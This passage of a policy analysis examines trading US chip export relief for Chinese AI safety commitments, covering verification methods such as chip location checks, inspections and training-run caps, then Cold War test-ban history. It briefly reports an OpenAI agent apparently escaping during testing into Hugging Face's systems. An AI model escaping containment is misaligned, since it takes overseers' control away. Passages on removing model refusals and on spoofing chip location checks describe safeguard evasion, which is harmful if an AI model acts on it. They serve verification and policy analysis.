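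McGuire helped design the controls and wants to keep them, but his assumptions are generous to Huawei. Huawei's output is still uncertain, with estimates for 2025 cited by Rhodium Group ranging from 200,000 chips to more than 700,000, though the higher end is within McGuire's range. Counting other manufacturers would probably widen the American lead. McGuire estimates that Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's total for 2025, while Cambricon's planned output would add only 12 percent to Huawei's.

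These percentages cover only what China can make in a year. Chinese labs use a good deal more than that, because they also have Nvidia chips bought before the bans, chips rented abroad and smuggled chips. Nobody outside China seems to have a reliable total.

The best-documented evasion of the controls involved manufacturing. Huawei obtained nearly three million dies for its AI chips, made by TSMC in 2023 and 2024, through two little-known Chinese design companies, Sophgo and PowerAir. That is enough for several years of Huawei's production at the rate the US government estimated for 2025. China's own capacity is also hard to judge because some "Chinese" chips contain dies made in Taiwan.

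The evidence on finished chips is mostly prices. Servers with Blackwell chips, which are illegal to sell to China without a licence, were on offer there in October for more than 20 million yuan. So smugglers are getting chips into China, but too few and at too high a price to meet demand. Prices don't measure how much of the shortage is due to American controls, because Beijing was also restricting imports and demand for AI was growing quickly.

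Large-scale relief would change these figures a lot. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. The smaller stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong has a combined score of about 9.5 billion. In McGuire's middle forecast, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, which would together score about 12 billion if all were as good as the 910C. On that estimate, Beijing was leaving unused the equivalent of roughly four-fifths of Huawei's annual output.

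How much chip exports would shrink the American lead depends on how many chips China would buy. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions.

Making new H200s for China could also reduce the computing power available to the United States, because H200s need some of the same scarce memory as Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, and that the United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The estimate assumes that manufacturers cannot increase the supply of memory at all, and it does not apply to the chips already in Hong Kong.

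### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from three to eight months, partly because they measure different things. In a Council on Foreign Relations article in spring 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, McGuire put the general gap between the two countries' leading models at about eight months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He compared their scores on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The comparison is between open-weight and closed models, so it gives a figure for China only because the best open-weight model happens to be Chinese. It also leaves out models that American companies have kept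 to themselves or released only to selected customers.

Epoch AI, a research group, looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about twice as long as in Raschka's general comparison. This is the most useful estimate for non-proliferation because Mythos was alarming for its hacking ability. It suggests that anyone could download a model with a dangerous hacking ability about half a year after that ability appears in a closed model.

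Chinese models can trail American ones by months despite a hardware gap of twenty to one, partly because training compute grows so quickly. McGuire notes that the compute used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a lab with a quarter of the leader's computing power could carry out the same training run about a year later, even without better methods. Chinese labs can also concentrate their chips on a few models, and better methods make up some of the difference.

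None of these estimates shows how far behind China would be without the controls. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, which suggests its models would be better with more chips. To train the model that made Mallaby doubt the controls, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips bought before the rules blocked such purchases, so the model was a poor test of the later restrictions.

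Model rankings also don't show whether a company has enough chips to serve all its customers. Rhodium Group argues that China needs huge amounts of compute to use AI in factories, logistics and the rest of its economy. This is a problem for Mallaby's view that the controls bring little benefit. If, as he expects, the country that uses AI most widely gains the advantage, a shortage of chips for running models could hurt China even if its best model were only weeks behind.

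### Which forms of relief are worth most?

Washington can legally withdraw any form of relief quickly. The export control law lets the Commerce Department change its rules without advance notice or public comment, and Washington imposed the H20 ban of April 2025 with only a letter. In practice, the forms of relief differ in what China would keep after a withdrawal. Based on the evidence above, the table ranks four forms by their value to China and by how easily Washington could withdraw them, with 1 as the most valuable or the easiest to withdraw.

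| Form of relief | Value to China | Ease of withdrawal | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | 1 | 4 | The machines, and the skills gained from using them |
| Current chips, such as the H200 and Blackwell | 2 | 3 | Every chip delivered |
| Remote access | 3 | 1 | Only the models already trained |
| Older chips, such as the H20 | 4 | 2 | Every chip delivered, but these matter less |

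**Chipmaking tools** would take the longest to help China, since a factory needs years to reach high output. But only they would remove the cause of China's shortage, and unlike imported chips, they would further Beijing's goal of independence. Washington would keep some leverage because the machines need foreign servicing and spare parts. Rhodium Group calls the controls on tools "foundational", in contrast to "transactional" controls that the United States imposes and lifts in bargaining. It expected Trump to keep the tool controls even while he loosened controls on chip sales.

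**Current chips** would help Chinese labs within months. Washington already allows licensed sales of the H200, so further relief would mean a higher cap, fewer conditions or access to Blackwell. The Hong Kong stockpile suggests that Beijing would offer little in return for more H200s. It might offer more for Blackwell, since Huawei did not plan to match even the H200 until late 2027. Washington could halt later deliveries, but chips already delivered would keep working for years.

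**Remote access** has several advantages for the United States as a concession. It was apparently going to supply a large part of China's advanced compute, yet the chips never enter China, and a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. The Commerce Department could also grant relief in small steps, by gradually raising the limit of 12 million points or by licensing particular data centres. But Beijing might discount such relief heavily, because rented chips are the easiest kind to lose. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to keep investing in Huawei's technology as insurance against another American reversal.

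Access to **older chips** would be worth little to China. Huawei and Cambricon already sell chips with higher performance scores than the H20, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 when they could. Its fast memory would still make it useful for running models, but China would be unlikely to restructure its AI industry to get it.

In April, Mallaby proposed a full repeal of the controls. If that included the limits on chipmaking tools, the United States would give up the part of the controls that China most wants gone and that would be hardest to restore if Beijing broke its promises. By June he favoured a smaller trade, which could be as limited as a higher allowance for rented chips.

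## What would China be asked to do, and could it be checked?

For a small concession on chips, such as a higher allowance for rented ones, Washington could ask for something equally small, like prompt warning of AI accidents. For full repeal of the chip controls, it could ask China to keep its most dangerous models off the internet, or even to limit the size of the models its companies train. The table lists seven possible commitments, ordered roughly from least to most demanding for China. Washington could add chip relief to its side of any of them.

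| Chinese commitment | American counterpart | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious AI incidents | Give the same warnings | Someone outside China reports the incident |
| Test models for biological and cyber dangers before release | Make testing compulsory for American companies | Outsiders test the released model |
| Keep misuse safeguards on models that companies run themselves | Require the same at home | Outsiders send the model dangerous requests |
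| Protect model weights from theft | Protect American weights | Usually only when a thief uses the model |
| Withhold open weights above a danger threshold | Hold American companies to the same threshold | The release is public |
| Control exports of chips and models to third parties | Keep controls on the same buyers | Chip registers, location checks and inspections |
| Cap the size of training runs | Accept the same cap | Monitoring of data centres and searches for hidden ones |

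How hard a promise would be for China to accept has little to do with how easily others could check it. Protecting model weights from theft is in China's own interest, yet outsiders could hardly tell whether it was doing so. A ban on publishing its best weights would upset much of its AI industry, but any breach would be public.

### What Beijing says it would accept

Chinese leaders already endorse the aim of keeping AI from terrorists, at least in general terms. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. He urged countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "prevent abuses and malicious use". The conference chair's statement called for stronger cooperation against terrorist organizations, extremist groups and international criminal networks that abuse AI. Both texts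 appear in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) by Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University.

The chair's statement is closer to Bessent's protocol than anything the two governments have published together, but it does not specify what anyone would have to do. Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for its dialogue with Washington, and that this leaves the Americans to propose much of the agenda.

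Chinese scholars have been more specific. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarizes the conditions for cooperation set out by Cai Cuihong, an AI governance scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal. China could exchange incident reports and testing methods, but would not accept "being folded passively into" reviews defined by the United States alone. She would limit cooperation to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models and cloud services as threats. She also insists on including developing countries. According to the newsletter, such views are not government policy, but they help shape the debate in China.

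Mallaby's plan could meet the demand for reciprocity if the two governments jointly wrote the rules for reviewing models. But he wants to restrict open models.

### Warnings and tests

In September China agreed to set up a channel for incident warnings. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal then under discussion as an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao would broaden it to include, for example, unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly found vulnerabilities in AI systems.

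Either government would first need to hear about an incident from its own companies. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand the models mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the power to handle a crisis. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

An unreported incident would probably be discovered only if it affected someone outside the lab. Xiao mentions a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An escape like that is hard to hide because an outside company has to deal with it, but a lab could easily keep quiet about one it stopped in time. Reports of those near misses might be the most useful.

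Testing before release would be more work. China would have to require its companies to check whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen, and to hold back the model if it could. The United States would need a similar rule, but so far it has only a voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), proposes that the two governments share testing methods without promising each other anything. Each would test because it thought testing wise, without waiting for the other. The commentary borrows this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. There would be no commitments to verify, but Washington would also have little to gain from China in exchange for chips.

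If the governments did make testing an obligation, they could partly check it by testing each other's released models. The testers would download the model or pay for access. They would give it a fixed set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a practice network, and try to get around its refusals. With an open-weight model, they could also retrain it to remove the refusals, as an attacker would. They would then compare the results with an agreed limit.

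This would show whether a model was dangerous, but not whether its developer had tested it. The result would also be provisional, because people keep finding better ways to prompt old models. Neither government could test a model that a company in the other country used only internally, and that company would be unlikely to let a rival government's officials in to test it. A joint technical body could run the tests instead and give the governments only a summary. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies the risk of losing control of AI, include such a body in a draft agreement discussed below.

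### Misuse safeguards and stolen weights

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. The great powers would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and "small pariah states". Like Mallaby's plan, this non-proliferation part would not require China to limit the power of its own models.

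Non-proliferation has three components, each modelled on controls for older weapons. "Compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, as governments do with material for nuclear bombs. "Information security" means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. "AI security" means detecting and blocking malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order screen orders for known pathogens.

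For China, AI security would mean requiring companies to check who their customers are, watch for abuse and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. American companies already do some of this. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about biology and hacking. An outsider could test whether a Chinese service refuses dangerous requests by opening an account and making one. Checking whether the company knows its customers would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues describe training a model to refuse as a "tame" problem, with a clear measure of success, but customer checks and coordination between countries as "wicked" problems that need constant attention.

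Information security requires a lab to keep out hackers and to stop its own employees from leaking a model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the second task harder. Beijing has good commercial reasons to want this security for China's closed models. Open-weight models can't be protected this way because their weights are already public.

Neither government could easily verify the other's security. To show that a lab was well protected, China would have to reveal its defences to American officials, which could help US intelligence agencies get past them. The deterrence half of *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this worse because it relies on each country being able to spy on and sabotage the other's AI projects, and it would be hard to secure a lab against terrorists while leaving it open to the other country's spies.

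Trust is already low. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum that accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, so better protection of weights would not prevent it.

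### Open weights above a danger threshold

Misuse safeguards and protection from theft work only while a company keeps control of its model. For Mallaby's purposes, China's most important promise would therefore be not to release the weights of dangerous models. Beijing would have to agree with Washington on a threshold for danger, test each new model against it, and make companies keep any model above it on servers they control.

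The same rule would hurt China much more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander report that almost all of China's models are open, while the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Chinese companies also win users abroad by releasing their models openly. According to Fudan University, developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese models because they perform well and cost little or nothing, and China's software tools and cloud services may spread along with them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI even as its officials met the Americans in September.

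MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see American pressure on open models as an indirect way to contain its AI industry. They point out that the United States does not restrict its own open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value" and promised to support them. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal that would give China more powerful chips in exchange for limiting its open models, which is close to what Mallaby proposes.

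Their argument is strongest if only China is asked to change. If Washington held American companies to the same threshold, Beijing would find it harder to call the demand containment, though Chinese companies would still lose more. But the administration would have to reverse its policy and overcome the free speech problem that McGuire raised. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce led talks about limiting foreign access to advanced models, which suggests that Beijing would consider limits on open release.

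Open models also have defensive uses. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's escaped agent in the Hugging Face incident. Chinese defenders have less access to the best closed models. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organizations in 15 countries so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. None of these organizations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should give up open models while the United States denies it the closed ones.

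Washington could respond by giving Chinese banks and hospitals some access to American models for cyber defence. The analyst Paul Triolo calls that idea "politically radioactive" in the United States. An easier alternative would be to tell China about serious flaws that American models find in software both countries use, which would fit Xiao's proposal for vulnerability notices.

The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold. It may already be too late to set it at Mythos's hacking ability, an obvious candidate because it caused the alarm. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, the best of them would have matched it in October or November. MIRI's researchers recommend that Washington start working with Beijing on standards for open weights and biological weapons. Such standards would affect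 fewer models than a rule on hacking, and Chinese companies would lose less from them.

A breach would be obvious within hours, because publishing a model's weights means announcing that anyone can download them. But by then it would be too late to recall the model or keep it from terrorists. The United States could respond by stopping chip deliveries or access to rented chips, which might deter the next release. If an employee leaked a model anonymously, though, Washington would have trouble proving whether Beijing had allowed it.

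### Exports to third parties

Large open-weight models still need expensive chips to run, so controlling who gets the chips would limit what a small group could do with a downloaded model. China would have to license exports of its own AI chips, pursue smugglers who sell American ones, and control who rents computing power from its companies. Both governments would have to agree on which buyers to exclude. They might agree fairly quickly on North Korea, but agreeing on Russia would be much harder.

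American export controls cannot do this alone for long. Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments within China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet domestic demand, but once they do, they will be able to supply buyers whom Washington has refused.

The most detailed work on tracking chips is about enforcing American export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that governments and companies could put in place within about a year. They think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

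Most of these checks start with a register of each chip's serial number, owner and authorized location, because inspectors cannot tell which chips are missing from a building unless they know which ones should be there.

A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message. The chip answers using a secret key built into it, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

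Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for a company like Nvidia. Nvidia is developing such a system for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. However, the method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it cannot detect theft from a warehouse. A smuggler could also delay the signal to make the chip's location less precise, use an unusually fast private line to make the chip seem closer, or take over one of the servers.

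A cruder check is to inspect a random sample of chips in person. The Commerce Department would pick serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would examine and return them. A chip that had left the country would probably not make it back in time. Data centres replace faulty chips anyway, so the disruption would be small. If a treaty applied the same check to both countries, though, American companies would have to send some of their chips to Chinese consulates, and Congress might object.

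On-site inspection is the oldest method and still one of the most reliable. Inspectors first study the export papers, stock list and floor plan. At the data centre, they compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register, check that the machines work, take photographs and report any discrepancy. They may face deliberate deception. In a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server company Super Micro, American prosecutors allege that the men illegally sent servers to China and replaced them with dummy machines carrying copied labels, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

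Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest continuous location checks, occasional video inspections, and visits when something looks wrong.

These methods were designed for a company or smuggler trying to deceive the US government, which China's government could do far more effectively. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that in a treaty, the chip designer, manufacturer, data centre and user might all work together against the inspectors. The Americans would have little reason to believe a location report from a Huawei chip running Huawei's software. China has the same worry about Nvidia. Fudan University describes concern that the H200s' compulsory testing in the United States gives Washington a chance to tamper with them or install back doors. Physical inspections partly avoid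 this problem, because an inspector can count the machines without trusting what their software reports.

### Caps on training runs

The most demanding commitment would be a form of arms control, limiting how powerful China's own models could become. MIRI researchers set out the most complete version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025). They believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement together, and each could veto any major decision.

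The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), the draft bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

These limits are severe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, already well behind the leading models in 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Proposals also disagree on where the danger starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that give a figure for banned training, and the figures range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

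Nobody can withdraw open-weight models that are already public, so the draft prohibits training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. People could then keep using these models but could not greatly improve them.

To enforce this, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites. That is very little computing power; the November rule on remote access lets one foreign data centre rent about 47 times as much to Chinese customers. Each country would submit a register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

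#### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as count them, because a count would not show whether they were training a forbidden model. The operator would declare in advance what each group of chips was going to do, and inspectors would compare this with the chips' power use, heat and network traffic. They could also repeat part of the declared work on other machines to see whether the results matched. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so slow connections between them could prevent training while still letting them run finished models. The chips would have to stay off if these measures did not give enough confidence.

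Researchers think the physical part of this is much closer to ready than the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as possible now, though they are laborious and don't provide continuous monitoring of a site. The paper cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, in which inspectors look for active deception and destroy sample chips to examine them, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip security features that could withstand a capable government. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips.

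Two papers from June 2026 illustrate the remaining problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that passes between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The design is meant to work without a processor that both sides have to trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers using AI to scan users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research, but notes that users or models could disguise that research.

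Little money by the AI industry's standards had gone into such work when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared in July 2025. The paper reported $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising type of secure hardware, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work.

#### Finding hidden data centres

Even perfect monitoring would cover only the chips that inspectors knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest part of any agreement based on computing power. They use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

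Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, but smaller data centres do look more like other buildings.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table scales up their figure for larger sites, assuming that the chips there work just as efficiently.

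| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | What the site would look like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | A building with cooling like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | A data centre with large cooling towers |

A site small enough to escape detection by satellite could therefore break the cap in less than two weeks. If a government hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of up to 100,000 H100s, though they think one that large would be difficult to conceal. Spies, whistleblowers, electricity records and surprise inspections would help find such sites. But the paper does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the agreement honestly at home, which would matter most in a deal between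 them.

A fixed limit would also become less useful as methods improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which would require inspectors to watch thousands of scientists as well as their machines.

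#### What China would get in return

The United States would have to accept the same limits and let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. It has far more chips than China, so it would have to declare more of them and leave more idle. China could object that the agreement would preserve the American lead, since everyone could keep using the models they already had.

Under the draft agreement, China and other members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while countries outside it would usually be refused. Any sale of chipmaking tools would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a country could build up its factories and then leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason to join. This resembles Mallaby's trade, except that the chips would come with permanent monitoring and China would give up far more for them.

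The draft also includes terms meant to stop China from taking the chips and then leaving the agreement. A member would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The researchers suggest that the two countries could even install switches that let each shut down the other's chips. If a former member tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. The threat of military strikes would be hard to believe if the country had nuclear weapons.

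## How did the superpowers get from the Cuban Missile Crisis to the NPT?

The first nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began four years before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The sticking point was inspections, which would also be the hardest part of any limit on AI training. Before the crisis, the two countries had also agreed to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica and had voted for a UN resolution that contained the main promises of the NPT. Mallaby's precedent starts with the crisis, so its value depends partly on how much the crisis changed.

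### Before the crisis

In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain also stopped while the three negotiated a permanent ban. All three countries hurried through their last tests that autumn, then stopped testing for almost three years from early November.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces how this pause broke down. American officials entered it confident that earthquake sensors would expose any Soviet cheating. By January 1959, data from their last test series suggested that underground explosions were easier to hide than they had thought. A small explosion can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet government regarded such visits as spying. In August 1960 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered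 three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had an angry meeting in Vienna in June 1961, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September. The same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance. Khrushchev turned this down. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, he also turned down a version that covered space and the oceans, which was more or less the treaty he signed in 1963.

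The Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in December 1959. It prohibits nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the main parties send observers anywhere there at any time. Moscow had nothing secret in Antarctica, so its consent suggests that it objected less to inspection itself than to what foreigners might see inside the Soviet Union.

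The idea of a non-proliferation treaty came from Ireland. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations since 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted his resolution. It called for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to hand over control of their weapons or help others make them, and other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The first two articles of the NPT follow this outline. The resolution left open what counted as handing over control when a nuclear state shared weapons with its allies, and the superpowers took another five years to settle that.

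### The crisis and the missiles in Turkey

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The same day, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

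The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In public, Kennedy promised only that the United States would not invade Cuba. But on the evening of the 27th his brother Robert, the attorney general, had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months. Robert Kennedy insisted on secrecy, and he returned a letter Dobrynin later brought him that recorded the promise. The 15 missiles in Turkey were gone by the end of April 1963. President Kennedy's former advisers acknowledged the deal only in the late 1980s.

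The crisis therefore ended in a trade, although for a quarter of a century it looked as if Khrushchev had simply backed down. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. This weakened the United States little, because the missiles in Turkey were obsolete and easy to attack, and American submarines could take over their targets. Neither man made any promise about the spread of nuclear weapons.

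The crisis gave Moscow a reason to be wary of arming its allies. Fidel Castro had urged Khrushchev to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Afterwards Castro wanted to keep the smaller Soviet nuclear weapons still on the island, but a Soviet envoy refused and the Soviet Union took them back. This is a plausible link between the crisis and the NPT, though Soviet diplomats talked about Germany instead when they negotiated the treaty.

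### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis the two leaders had no quick way to reach each other. The Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long letters, and he had later messages broadcast on Moscow radio to save time. The editor of an American magazine had campaigned for a direct line since 1960. The crisis made the idea urgent, but the two governments still took eight months to agree to set one up, in June 1963. They chose teleprinters over telephones because speech is easier to mishear and leaves less time to think.

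Negotiators also returned to the test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, thinking he was accepting an American figure. He wrote to Kennedy that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. According to TIME, the Americans came down to seven in February 1963, but Khrushchev would go no higher than three. The two sides also had not agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search, so a compromise on the number of inspections would not have been enough for a deal.

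In a conciliatory speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July Khrushchev said that a limited ban was feasible because it would avoid the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. When he met the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, on 15 July, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. He and his British colleague put on record that they preferred a complete ban, then moved on to the limited one. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

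The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could check on the others from outside their borders by sampling the air for radioactive dust and listening for explosions in the sea. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades, and the United States conducted most of its tests after signing.

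History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed* credits the Cuban crisis with a major part in reviving the talks. That seems right about the mood, but Khrushchev may have had another motive. Chinese and Soviet delegations were quarrelling in Moscow in July, and on the 18th Harriman cabled Washington that Khrushchev was preoccupied above all with his struggle against the Chinese communists. Harriman expected him to get as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that China would be alone in refusing. He presented this only as a theory, but if he was right, the Soviet Union was already using an agreement with its main enemy to put pressure on its most important ally.

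### China's bomb

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, describes the secret study behind this forecast. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He added that many others could follow as the bomb got cheaper.

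China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. American officials had expected the test. In September, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against a unilateral attack on the Chinese nuclear programme but thought it worth asking whether the Soviet Union would act with them. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, showed no interest. Less than two years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials were willing to consider joint military action with the Soviet Union against a country that the Soviet Union was still bound by treaty to defend.

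Johnson then asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, to study how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members disagreed at first but were unanimous by January 1965. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* argued that China's test was pushing India and Japan towards bombs of their own. If either built one, the committee expected Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and eventually Germany, though some Americans were tempted to welcome an Indian or Japanese bomb as a counterweight to China. The committee also thought that even friendly nuclear powers would make deterrence less stable and reduce American influence.

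The committee wanted Johnson to seek a treaty quickly and put strong pressure on countries that might refuse to join. It thought he would need Soviet support and could get it, because the Soviet Union was increasingly vulnerable to nuclear weapons in its neighbours' hands. Its proposed inducements were mostly for the countries that would have to go without the bomb. India, for example, might get prestigious scientific programmes and American backing for a larger role in the United Nations. The committee also suggested offering Moscow further arms control, including a cut of perhaps 30 percent in both sides' long-range missiles and bombers.

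Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about these recommendations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the committee's meeting with Johnson, and the White House kept the report out of public discussion. Johnson did not formally endorse it until June. By then the main obstacle was an American plan for NATO.

### The shared NATO force

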